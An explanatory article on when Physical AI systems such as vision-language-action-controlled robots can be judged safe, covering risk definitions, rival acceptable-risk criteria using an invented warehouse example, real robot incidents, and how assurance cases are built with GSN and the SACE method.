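# When a Physical AI system can be judged safe for people: assurance cases, constraints and transparency

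## What Physical AI is and what "safe" means for it

Physical AI means machines that sense their surroundings, use a learned model to decide what to do, and then act on the physical world. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Robot arms, delivery robots and humanoids can be Physical AI systems. A welding arm that only repeats one recorded path is not, because it makes no decisions. "Embodied AI" means the same thing. Perlo, Robey and colleagues concede in *Embodied AI* (2025) that the term is partly marketing, used to set recent products apart from ordinary robotics.

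Most working robots are still of an older type. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, put the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, most of them single-purpose machines for repetitive jobs. Humanoids are a small but fast-growing group. Makers shipped about 2,500 in 2024, and one projection for 2026 is around 82,000. The usual way to protect people from an industrial robot is a fence with a locked gate. Makers want to sell Physical AI systems for use in aisles, on pavements and in kitchens, where a fence would prevent the robots from doing their job.

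Every machine that moves among people carries some risk, so "safe" means that the risk remaining after all protective measures is low enough to accept for a stated use. How low it has to be is partly a political question.

This section uses an invented warehouse robot, with invented figures, as an example. The robot weighs 120 kg, has wheels and one arm, and carries boxes through aisles it shares with workers. It is controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. The warehouse runs 100 of these robots for 4,000 hours a year each, or 400,000 robot-hours a year in total.

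### From camera to motor

Cameras on the warehouse robot photograph the aisle, and sensors in the joints measure the arm's position and speed. The VLA takes the images, the sensor readings and the instruction, and outputs a short series of movement targets, such as moving the gripper 3 cm forward and the wheels slightly left. A motion controller, conventional software that runs many times faster than the model, converts each target into motor currents and corrects for load and friction. The motors move the robot, which changes the scene, and the cycle repeats with new images.

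A safety controller runs alongside this chain. It is a separate, much simpler computer with its own sensors, such as a laser scanner that measures the distance to whatever is in front of the robot. It can slow the robot or cut power to its motors whatever the VLA has proposed. Engineers keep it separate so that it can be checked more easily than the VLA. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of OpenVLA, an open-source model, as 7 billion parameters, and nobody can read through those to find out what a robot will do when a worker kneels down. A rule that stops the motors when anything enters a marked zone fits on a page, and a tester can try it from every side. But the controller can respond only to what its sensors measure, and a laser scanner that measures distance can't detect that the box in the gripper is about to slip.

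Even a sensible proposal from the model can lead to unsafe motion. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey from a company laboratory and several Chinese universities, lists ways this happens: a sensor drifts, a position estimate goes stale, a message arrives late, or the brakes are too weak. In each case, an assumption behind the proposal no longer holds. The same command can also have different results depending on the robot's state. An empty robot told to "stop at the end of the shelf" does so, but a fully loaded one with worn brakes ends up in the cross-aisle.

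### What a vision-language-action model changes

Robot software used to consist of separate modules for perception, planning and control, and engineers could specify and test each one. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from a new non-profit, describes the shift from such pipelines to large general models that accept orders like "unload the truck". Li and colleagues divide a VLA into a visual encoder, a language model and an action decoder, and they write what the whole thing computes as a conditional probability:

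$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l)$$

Here $l$ is the instruction, $o_{\le t}$ is everything the cameras and joint sensors have recorded up to time $t$, $a_t$ is the next action and $\theta$ is the set of network parameters. The policy $\pi_\theta$ gives each possible action a probability. Many VLAs output a whole sequence of future actions from a single observation, because this makes the motion smoother. However, if a robot moving at 1 metre per second carries out a half-second sequence before it processes a new image, it travels half a metre relying on an old one.

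Developers train the vision and language parts on web images and text first. Then they train the model on demonstrations, many of which come from people steering a robot through a task by remote control. One public collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot. The usual objective at this stage is behaviour cloning, which means minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i(\theta)$$

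where $N$ is the number of recorded moments in all the demonstrations together, and $p_i(\theta)$ is the probability that the policy gives to what the demonstrator actually did at moment $i$. In words: choose the parameters that make the demonstrators' actions as probable as possible. The formula has no term for injury or for distance to a person. Whatever caution the robot shows after this stage comes from caution in the demonstrations or from the earlier web training. If no demonstrator ever worked while a colleague reached into the same shelf, the demonstrations hold no right answer for that moment. Developers can add safety terms in further training, and Li and colleagues survey several methods, but plain behaviour cloning leaves them out.

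An engineer can list every motion of a fixed-path arm before it leaves the factory. The person judging a Physical AI robot has no such list to approve, because the robot can make motions that nobody programmed. This ability is a selling point, since it lets the robot handle unfamiliar boxes. Its instructions can also be ambiguous. For example, a warehouse robot may be told to "clear aisle 7" without being told whether that includes a stepladder with a worker on it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* uses the term "semantic-physical gap" for this problem, in which abstract instructions omit the geometry, dynamics and contact limits that matter.

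Reliability engineers traditionally count broken parts, such as a camera that stops working or a relay that sticks. But a VLA can also misjudge a scene while every camera, cable and chip works to specification. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table. No part has failed, so the failure rates of parts can't be used to estimate how often this will happen.

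Published success rates for such models are typically 80% to 90% in controlled benchmarks, according to the Physical AI Safety Institute. Rachman and colleagues calculate that even a machine that acts as intended 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes a day if it made 10,000 movements a day. At that rate, 100 warehouse robots would make 10,000 mistakes a day. Most would be harmless, such as setting a box down crooked, but if one in 10,000 endangered somebody, there would be one dangerous mistake every day.

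The Physical AI Safety Institute is not very worried about these everyday failures because, it argues, developers must fix them to have a product to sell. It worries more about models that do very well in evaluations and then cause unexpected harm in real use. That concern seems right. The argument about everyday failures is more convincing for homes than for warehouses, where the firm that buys the robots may accept a failure rate that the workers walking next to them would not.

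### Ways a robot can injure people

On 12 November 2025, a humanoid robot performing at a science museum in Xiangyang, China, kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. A member of staff was steering the robot by remote control and "did not properly judge the safe distance", a museum official said, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her at Hubei*. The site had no solid barrier, cordon or attendant on guard, according to the magazine 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026). The case shows how much an injury can depend on where people stand and what separates them from the machine, but it is not evidence about learned models, because the misjudgement was human.

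Crushing is usually worse than a blow of the same force, because a second surface, such as a shelf, a wall or the floor, keeps the body from moving away. In September 2026 a packing robot in a food factory in Goseong, South Korea, stopped, and two workers went underneath to inspect it. The police believe that one came out, assumed that his colleague had done the same and restarted the machine. The colleague died four days later, the Seoul daily 서울신문 reported in *[속보] 로봇에 압착된 40대 작업자 끝내 숨져… 식품 제조공장서 점검 중 사고* (2026). Restarting a machine with somebody still inside is an old danger of industrial robots, and a learned model does not remove it. The warehouse robot could similarly pin a hand against a shelf if someone restarted it too soon after a jam.

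Two-legged robots can also fall on people, sometimes because someone has switched them off. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, lists control methods that cope with hardware failures and falls among recent research trends. A wheeled robot tips over less easily, but it can still tip over if it is on a ramp and holding a heavy box with its arm raised.

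Other injuries come from what the robot carries. A box that slips from the gripper above head height is dangerous even if the robot is standing still. A care robot carrying a pot of coffee can scald someone without touching them. The same arm running the same software poses a different danger when it holds a knife than when it holds a cushion, and no one can tell from the arm's data sheet which it will hold.

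Finally, the machine can carry out a wrong decision even when its brakes, motors and motion controller all work correctly. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says that "a stable controller may faithfully execute an unsafe objective". A recent accident comes close to this. On Monday 26 October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn drove onto a pedestrian crossing on a red light, and a city bus braked sharply. Standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured, all of them inside the bus, according to the transport company in ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*.

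El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* reports an explanation from Starship Technologies, which developed the robot. It was dark, a lit billboard stood behind the traffic lights, and the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's position. Those conditions could have caused a misreading even if every part worked. But the company also said that the robot's light sensor had not worked properly, so its explanation includes both a confusing scene and a faulty part. By Starship's own count, in Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Verletzte* (2026), its robots had crossed that junction successfully more than 4,000 times and had driven 24 million km in all. How reassuring this is depends on how many of those crossings took place in the dark with the billboard lit.

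### Hazard, harm, risk and operating domain

Safety engineers distinguish between harm and hazard, which everyday speech mixes up. Harm is an injury, such as a broken wrist. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a moving robot arm within reach of a person, and it may last for months without hurting anyone.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A bruise once a month and a death once a century are both risks, and neither number alone describes them. Likelihood needs a unit, and for a fleet the natural one is the robot-hour. If the warehouse robots crushed a hand once in every million robot-hours, the expected number per year would be

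$$100 \times 4{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.4$$

or one crushed hand every two and a half years. A single robot of the same type would take 250 years on average to do it. The rate per hour is identical, yet the owner of one robot will probably never see the accident and the owner of a hundred should expect it.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures are in place. The maker limits the arm's force, the safety controller stops the wheels when someone steps in front, and workers learn to keep their hands out of the shelf while the robot is busy. These measures never remove all risk. For example, a scanner near the floor will detect legs in the aisle but miss an arm reaching across from the next aisle.

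All of these quantities depend on the operating domain, which is the stated set of tasks, places, people, loads and conditions for which a safety claim is made. The warehouse robot's domain might cover closed boxes of up to 15 kg, dry and level floors, lit aisles, and adult employees who have had an hour's briefing. A visiting school class, a wet floor or an open crate of bottles would be outside it. The robot may well cope with all of these, but nobody has claimed or gathered evidence that it will.

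### A configured system in a stated use

A model cannot be judged safe on its own, because the same vision-language-action (VLA) model can control a light table-top arm that could at worst bruise a finger or a 120 kg machine that could break a leg. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* ties every safety claim to a particular configuration, set of tasks, body, environment, division of authority and set of evidence. A new gripper, a camera mounted 10 cm lower or a software update changes the configuration, so evidence from before the change may no longer apply.

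Checking each part separately does not solve this problem. Suppose the developers of the VLA count on the safety controller to stop the robot within half a metre, but the engineers who tuned that controller tested it only with an unloaded robot. Both parts pass their own tests, but the robot needs more distance to stop when it carries a load, and it hits someone. Similarly, two redundant sensors can each pass their tests and still fail together because they share a power supply. A maker can still establish a lot about a product before it has a buyer, such as how hard the arm can push or how often the safety controller fails. These facts inform the safety judgement about a particular site but cannot replace it.

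Several parties share that judgement:

- The maker builds the robot, trains or licenses the VLA and states what the machine is for.
- The integrator fits it to a site: chooses the gripper, sets speeds and stopping zones, connects it to the warehouse software.
- The assessor, ideally independent of both, examines the argument for safety and the evidence behind it, which together form the assurance case.
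- The authority is the public body that sets the rules and can stop the machine.
- The operator is the firm that runs the robot every day and has to keep it inside its operating domain. (News reports often use the word for the person with the remote control.)

Responsibility can be hard to divide in practice. In the Xiangyang incident, Unitree made the robot, an exhibition company supplied the man who steered it, and the museum invited the children. More than nine months later, the parties were still discussing how to divide responsibility, though the OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with a machine-written summary, records a settlement between the family and the museum operator. An amusement-park manager told 中国新闻周刊 that the trade has no common standard, so people who run such shows do not know what counts as compliant.

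In Tallinn, the bus's insurer compensates the passengers regardless of fault and may then seek reimbursement from the robot's owner, an official of the Estonian Motor Insurance Bureau explained in ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*. This procedure starts only after people are injured, and it does not require anyone to have judged beforehand whether the robot could read those traffic lights at night.

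## How much risk is acceptable

Once engineers have estimated the residual risk of the warehouse robots, somebody has to decide whether it is low enough. Laws and standards mostly leave that decision open. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must judge its residual risk acceptable, and under a framework from the US standards institute NIST, organisations compare the risk with a tolerance of their own. But in *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) point out that neither document specifies what "acceptable" means. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) quote the car industry's standard ISO 26262, which defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. The standard defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", a criterion engineers cannot test a robot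 against.

Engineers, regulators and ethicists have proposed four criteria that are more definite: a fixed numerical limit on risk, reduction of risk as far as is reasonably practicable, comparison with whatever the machine replaces, and a list of constraints. A firm should choose its criterion before it has any results. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) places this choice in the planning stage, before any analysis. The paper is about general-purpose AI, but the order matters for robots too, because a firm that already knows how many people its robots have injured can choose whichever criterion that number meets.

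### A fixed numerical limit

He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, make the case for a number. They consider it impractical to prove that a robot with a large learned model is safe in every possible situation. They want developers to prove a weaker statement:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[f(s)] < \theta$$

Here $s$ is a scenario, a sequence of events the robot might encounter, and $P$ describes how often each scenario occurs in use. In the simplest version, $f(s)$ is 1 if the robot fails in that scenario and 0 otherwise, so the left side is the failure rate. Developers can use statistics to show that they have met the limit $\theta$, although this is hard for rare events. They can lower $\theta$ as the system improves.

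If the limit for the warehouse is one serious injury per million robot-hours, the fleet is allowed 0.4 a year. The formula can't determine whether that is too many. He and colleagues take their examples of $\theta$ from aircraft ($10^{-9}$ per flight hour) and self-driving cars ($5 \times 10^{-7}$ "per population"). Both figures need careful interpretation.

The aviation figure started from accident records. According to JAR-25's *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, guidance to a European airworthiness code, operational and airframe-related causes led to about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems accounted for some 10% of these. That makes one system-caused accident per 10 million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a worse record, four per 10 million hours, and presents one per 10 million as a target for improvement. It then assumes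 that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and shares the target among them:

$$\frac{10^{-7}}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}$$

So the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours applies to a single failure condition, and the limit for the whole aircraft is a hundred times higher. MathPages, a private mathematics site, likewise gives an example in which two systems on one aircraft are each allowed the full $10^{-9}$. The training firm Sassofia (2024) explains that the requirement means the failure is not expected to occur during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type.

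Anyone who applies the limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour to robots also has to divide the total acceptable risk among failure conditions. At that rate, one failure condition would cause an accident in the warehouse fleet every 2,500 years on average, and a hundred would cause one every 25 years. Koopman and Widen write that carmakers tend to check hazards one at a time, and that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to quantify the total risk. UL 4600, a later standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards. If the warehouse firm allowed each of 20 hazards one serious injury per million robot-hours, every hazard could meet its limit while the fleet seriously injured eight people a year.

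The figure for cars comes from an opinion survey of 499 people in China, reported in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019). About half answered questions about human-driven cars and the other half about self-driving ones. A later paper, *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent), explains the method and adds a South Korean sample. Interviewers approached people in places like parks, shopping malls and bus stations. Respondents read statements like "for every 10,000 persons per year, 1 person died in road traffic crashes", with death rates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, and said how easily they could accept each one. The researchers fitted a curve to the share of people who accepted each rate and used it to estimate the rate that half would accept.

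| Deaths per million people per year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Half accept, human-driven cars | 10 | 2.1 |
| Half accept, self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Actual road deaths, as cited in the study | 85 | 188 |

The Chinese figure of 0.5 per million is the $5 \times 10^{-7}$ that He and colleagues quote. It is a person's yearly risk of dying in traffic, although they call it a crash rate. In a country of 1.4 billion people, it would allow 700 road deaths a year. If it were a crash rate, it would allow only 700 crashes of any kind, which is a far stricter limit.

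It is also a weak basis for a universal limit. The 50% cut-off is a choice, and a stricter one would give a lower limit. South Korean respondents accepted more than four times the Chinese figure. In an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, the survey team called the first survey's results "not conclusive". The second survey did support the finding that people in both countries wanted self-driving cars to be roughly four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Because this ratio was similar in both countries, it is better to use than the absolute number.

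### As far as reasonably practicable

Under British health and safety law, an employer has to keep reducing risk until the money, time or trouble needed for the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The law does not require a numerical target.

Suppose a second laser scanner at shelf height would halve the fleet's 0.4 serious injuries a year. Each scanner costs €2,000 and lasts five years, so equipping all 100 robots would cost €200,000 and prevent one serious injury over that time. If the firm only has to meet a fixed limit of one injury per million robot-hours, it already does and can leave the scanners out. Under the British rule, it has to buy them unless €200,000 is grossly disproportionate to the benefit of preventing an injury such as a crushed hand. If the price falls to €500 per scanner, the argument for leaving them out becomes much weaker under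 the same rule.

The rule also accounts for usefulness. A robot that stops whenever anyone is within 10 metres hurts nobody but delivers very few boxes, and the firm can count the lost work as a cost. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off for cars, where very cautious driving reduces mobility.

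Taken alone, the rule would pass a very dangerous machine if no affordable measure could make it safer. Industrial safety therefore combines the rule with three bands of risk. Risk in the top band is unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing it, risk in the middle band is tolerable if the firm has done what is practicable, and risk in the bottom band is broadly acceptable. Tech Wire Asia's *How safe is 'safe enough' for self-driving cars?* reports that Liu, Yang and Xu applied these bands to self-driving cars and put any car less safe than human drivers in the top one. Their "tolerable" criterion is the factor of four to five. Their "broadly acceptable" criterion, which half the respondents hoped for, is about a hundredth of the risk of current traffic. The bands therefore still require numerical limits, which in this case come from a comparison with people.

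### At least as safe as what it replaces

"Positive risk balance" means that the new machine causes less harm overall than the person or machine it replaces. Koopman and Widen trace the term to a report from the German transport ministry. That report also set other conditions, such as a ban on choosing victims by personal characteristics when a crash is unavoidable, but the car industry usually singles out the risk balance. The robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise made it the main criterion in their public statements about safety.

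Accepting robots if they injure fewer people than the old way of working did is appealing, because keeping the old way would mean more injuries. Some policy researchers would allow self-driving cars on the road once they are only slightly safer than the average human driver. They think these cars would gain experience, improve faster and save more lives in the long run. Liu and colleagues doubt this because they think early crashes would cause an over-reaction and put people off the technology.

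How much risk is acceptable depends on the baseline. According to Koopman and Widen, it is hard to compare human and automated driving fairly. For instance, a robotaxi that drives only in good weather should not get credit for beating a national average that includes icy nights. Regulators have also chosen a stricter baseline than average human driving, which includes driving by people who are drunk or exhausted. UN Regulation 157 and the EU's rules for automated vehicles, which Nolte and colleagues review, treat risk as unreasonable if it is higher than with a "competently and carefully driven" vehicle.

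A warehouse has a usable baseline if its accident book is complete. The firm can compare serious injuries in the aisles before and after the robots arrive, if it counts the same kinds of injury and allows for changes in the amount of work. But with two or three injuries a year, it will take many years to tell an improvement from luck.

### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, object to treating safety as one quantity to minimise. They propose calling a system acceptably safe when it satisfies a set of constraints. These are limits that the people affected by the system, or their representatives, place on its risks or other aspects of its behaviour. One constraint will usually be that overall risk is low enough, and others can come from law, ethics or the needs of people nearby.

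Koopman and Widen's evidence is a list of incidents involving robotaxis and other automated vehicles. Many are crashes, but some would not be counted as crashes. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work. Often the car had stopped because it could not handle a situation, which lowered its own risk of a crash but put it in the way of a fire engine. Nobody definitively showed that a person came to harm in these cases, but delays to emergency crews are a safety matter. In another case, the makers of a driving system had programmed it to roll slowly through stop signs. Koopman and Widen argue that even if a study found that this prevented rear-end collisions, the public would probably still regard automated law-breaking as an unreasonable risk.

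For the warehouse robot, a list of constraints might include the following:

- The fleet causes at most one serious injury per million robot-hours.
- No group of workers faces a higher risk than before the robots came.
- A robot that shuts down never blocks a fire exit.

The first item is a fixed limit and the second is a comparison with the past, so the proposal can include the rival criteria as constraints. Koopman and Widen themselves list positive risk balance as a possible constraint. Under the proposal, though, the firm can't make up for breaking one constraint by doing very well on another, so a fleet with an excellent injury record still fails if it blocks fire exits.

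In *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), of the Norwegian assurance company DNV, extend the idea to any complex system, autonomous or not. They write each constraint as a contract, made up of a guarantee and the assumptions under which it holds. The guarantee about fire exits might assume that the robot's map shows every exit. An assessor can then check separately whether the robot keeps the guarantee and whether the map is right.

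Nolte and colleagues criticise the new definitions. They argue that existing definitions of risk already leave room for more than physical harm, and that Koopman and Widen's added term "loss" mostly moves the complexity elsewhere. They would rather widen "harm" to include violations of what people value, such as mobility or obedience to the law. This is largely a dispute about vocabulary, since both sides want to count more than injuries. Deciding who writes the list of constraints is a more practical difficulty. If the warehouse firm writes it, the firm can leave out any constraint it expects to fail. If everybody affected may add to it, some constraints will conflict. Koopman and Widen expect some constraints to emerge only after deployment, for example through court decisions.

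### When fewer injuries fall on the wrong people

Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that halve total road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. The warehouse could have a similar problem. Suppose 180 pickers and 20 cleaners work in its aisles. The robots take over much of the heavy lifting, which used to injure pickers. They also run during the night shift, when the cleaners kneel to scrub under the shelves. The invented figures for serious injuries per year are:

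| | Before | After | Yearly risk per person, before | Yearly risk per person, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickers (180) | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 300 |
| Cleaners (20) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 |
| All | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |

The robots cause all of the cleaners' 0.4 injuries and none of the pickers' injuries. The cleaners never lifted the boxes, so they gain nothing from the robots.

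The fleet just meets a fixed limit of one serious injury per million robot-hours, but that limit does not depend on who gets hurt. A defender of fixed limits can respond by setting a limit for each person. If no worker may face more than a 1 in 100 chance of serious injury a year, the cleaners' risk is over the limit, although the pickers' is within it.

The fleet probably fails the reasonably practicable rule at first, because the firm could, at little cost, keep the robots out of any aisle where a cleaner is working. Once it does so, the fleet passes, even if the cleaners still face more risk than the pickers.

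Positive risk balance compares the totals. With $R_k$ for the yearly injuries in group $k$, it requires

$$\sum_k R_k^{\text{after}} < \sum_k R_k^{\text{before}}$$

and 1.0 is less than 2.0, so the fleet passes easily. A constraint that protects each group is stricter:

$$R_k^{\text{after}} \le R_k^{\text{before}} \quad \text{for every group } k$$

The cleaners' injuries rise from 0.2 to 0.4, so the fleet fails. But under Koopman and Widen's proposal, it fails only if someone has put the constraint on the list.

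Defenders of positive risk balance can fairly object that a strict rule for every group could injure more people than it protects. Removing the robots would prevent 0.2 serious injuries a year among the cleaners but add 1.2 among the pickers. This objection would be decisive if the firm could only keep the robots as they are or remove them, but it can also reroute them around the cleaners for very little money. That would keep most of the benefit without leaving the cleaners to bear the added risk. The firm faces a hard choice only if no such remedy is available.

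A vote would not settle the matter, because if all 200 people voted, the pickers could win by 180 to 20. Van Lier and colleagues draw on the philosopher Behnam Taebi's distinction between social acceptance, or whether people put up with a risk, and ethical acceptability, or whether it is right to impose it on them. People may accept a risk because they lack information or a realistic alternative. A cleaner who works for an outside contractor may never have seen the injury figures and may have no other job available. Van Lier and colleagues would ask who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it, and who can obtain protection or redress. The warehouse firm would have trouble justifying the cleaners' situation on all three counts.

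People can also reject a risk that it would be reasonable to impose. Liu and colleagues asked 292 students to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car, each described as being as safe as the average human driver. Students who read about the self-driving car were less willing to accept the risk, and their lower trust in the car accounted for the difference. Surveys like this measure acceptance, which is useful to a firm that wants customers, and they can reveal concerns that engineers have overlooked. But a risk threshold isn't fair just because half the respondents accept it.

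### Robots in homes

For a home robot that tidies, carries dishes and fetches things from high shelves, there is no agreed human baseline, such as serious injuries per hour of tidying. The robot might also do work that nobody did before, or introduce dangers that a person does not, such as falling on a child with its full weight.

This problem affects positive risk balance most. Its defenders could borrow the approach of UN Regulation 157 and compare the robot with an imagined competent and careful adult instead of with statistics. That works for single decisions, such as whether to carry a full kettle over a crawling baby, because most people would agree on what such an adult would do. It is less helpful for judging a gripper that drops one glass in 50,000, because nobody knows how often a careful adult drops one.

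A developer can test a robot against a fixed limit without knowing how often humans fail, but someone still has to choose the limit. The aviation figure came from decades of accident data, and respondents in the car surveys read road-death statistics before they answered. Home robots have no comparable record of accidents or deaths. Liu and colleagues would reply that surveys suit a technology that isn't yet in wide use, when too little is known for a full cost-benefit analysis. The difficulty is that, in their own results, people live with road risks many times higher than those they say they would accept.

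An average can also hide a high risk in a minority of homes. Suppose a million home robots each run 500 hours a year and just meet the warehouse limit of one serious injury per million hours. They seriously injure 500 people a year, or one per 2,000 homes. If all the injuries happen in the one home in 20 that has a toddler, those families face a risk of 1 in 100 a year. The formula from He and colleagues can account for this, because $f(s)$ can take values other than 0 and 1. A developer could give more weight to injuries to children, or prove a separate limit for homes with toddlers. Either way, someone has to decide how much more a child's injury counts.

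The reasonably practicable rule is attractive here mainly because it needs no human baseline. The maker compares the robot with and without a given safety measure. Suppose fitting a €50 padded cover to each of a million robots prevents a tenth of those 500 yearly injuries for five years. The covers cost €50 million and prevent 250 injuries, or €200,000 per injury, the same as for the warehouse scanner. Before the first sale, though, the figure of 500 is a guess. Defenders of the rule can answer that a rough guess is often enough, because the maker can leave out a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Even so, the rule can't show that the robot should be in a home with a toddler at all, so it also needs an upper limit on risk.

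Constraints are the easiest to write without a baseline. A parent, a paediatrician and an engineer could quickly agree that the robot must not carry hot liquids near a child or lean over a cot. But the robot may be unable to recognise a child under a blanket. Koopman and Widen accept that a system will meet situations its designers did not foresee, so they say it must recognise when it is outside its limits and respond safely, and the maker must keep finding and reducing risks after the sale. The first requirement is demanding because learned models are bad at recognising unfamiliar situations.

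For autonomous robots that continue to learn, including ones for household chores, Van Lier and colleagues accept residual risk only if it is limited, the decision to tolerate it can be publicly justified, and people can revise the assessment later. They also want robots to be proven in public settings before they are allowed into private ones. Revision matters in a home because the people in it change. A baby who stays in her cot when the robot arrives may be crawling three months later. Her family will notice, but they will rarely know what the maker assumed about children on the floor.

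## How an assurance case is built

Suppose the warehouse firm has chosen its criterion: at most one serious injury per million robot-hours, plus constraints that protect the cleaners and keep the fire exits clear. The firm still needs reasons to believe that its robots will meet this criterion, and an assurance case sets them out. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when safety is its only subject. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the method has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

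An assurance case combines the documents produced by safety work, such as test reports, with an argument that shows how they support the conclusion that the risk is acceptable. In *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) write that makers of automated vehicles can no longer justify a release just by collecting these documents.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the robot stops before it reaches a person kneeling in its path". Evidence is something an assessor can inspect, such as a brake-test report or a maintenance log. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

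Assurance cases sometimes leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose the maker supports the claim about kneeling people with 500 successful test stops. These are good evidence only if the test floor was as slippery as the aisle, the robot carried as much weight, and the test dummy looked like a kneeling person to the scanner. If the maker writes these conditions down, an assessor can question each one. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published case about AI and cyberattacks because it attaches evidence directly to a claim, with no argument in between.

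Many industries draw their safety cases in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of symbols:

| Element | Symbol | Example from the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The robot stops before it reaches a kneeling person |
| Strategy (an argument step) | Parallelogram | Argue separately about detection, reaction and braking |
| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Brake-test report |
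| Context | Rounded rectangle | Description of the operating domain |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | Mechanics replace worn brake pads on schedule |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Why these three steps cover the whole stop |

In the drawing, arrows lead from the top claim down through smaller claims to the evidence. A diamond under a claim means that the author has not supported it yet. A small black square, called an assurance claim point, marks a place where the author gives separate reasons for trusting an item. Loba and colleagues use these squares to separate the risk argument (how the design reduces danger) from the confidence argument (why anyone should believe the risk argument). For example, the braking distance belongs in the risk argument, and the calibration certificate of the instrument that measured it belongs in the confidence argument.

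Authors can also reuse a pattern, a ready-made piece of argument with blanks in curly brackets, such as "{system} is sufficiently safe". This saves effort and spreads good practice, but Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, warn that reusing an argument in the wrong context can be dangerous. An author can fill in every blank without checking that the pattern fits the machine.

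### What the top claim has to name

"The warehouse robot is safe" is a poor top claim, because nobody could say what would prove it wrong. A usable version is much longer:

> The warehouse robot runs VLA version 4.2 and safety-controller software 2.0, and has the standard gripper. It carries closed boxes of up to 15 kg through the dry, level, lit aisles of this warehouse, among adults who have had the briefing. The shift supervisor can stop any robot, and only the supervisor may restart one. Under these conditions, the fleet causes at most one serious injury per million robot-hours and keeps to the listed constraints.

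The version numbers and the gripper are included because evidence about one configuration may not apply to another. The sentence about the supervisor specifies who has authority over the machine, including the authority to restart it. In the fatal accident in Goseong, a worker restarted a machine while his colleague was still underneath it.

Without the last sentence, two assessors could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the robot passes. Assurance methods generally don't supply a criterion for passing. The University of York's method, described next, explicitly requires someone else to define "sufficiently safe".

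### SACE, from the aisle to the tests

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out York's method for autonomous systems. The method divides the top claim into two claims, that the system is safe inside its operating domain and that it remains safe when it ends up outside. Eight stages then produce the argument and evidence for both claims. Engineers return to earlier stages whenever a later one reveals a new hazard.

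In the first stage, the engineers describe what the robot does on its own, where it does it and what situations it will meet. The hard part is choosing the level of detail. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose domain description lists "walls" and "doors" but not their materials. This omits a fact that matters for safety, because a laser scanner may not detect a translucent door. For a shuttle bus among pedestrians, they would list children and adults separately. The warehouse engineers would need "person kneeling" as well as "person walking", but listing every posture would create more combinations than they could analyse.

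The second stage looks for hazardous scenarios by going through the robot's decisions. For each decision, the engineers compare the real situation, what the robot believes and what it could do. Adapted to a robot driving down an aisle, part of the analysis looks like this:

| Person in the path? | Robot believes there is one? | Robot's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Keep going | Collision |
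| Yes | No | Keep going | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Stop and wait | No collision, but the robot may block the aisle |
| No | Yes | Stop and wait | The robot may block the aisle for no reason |
| No | No | Keep going | Safe |

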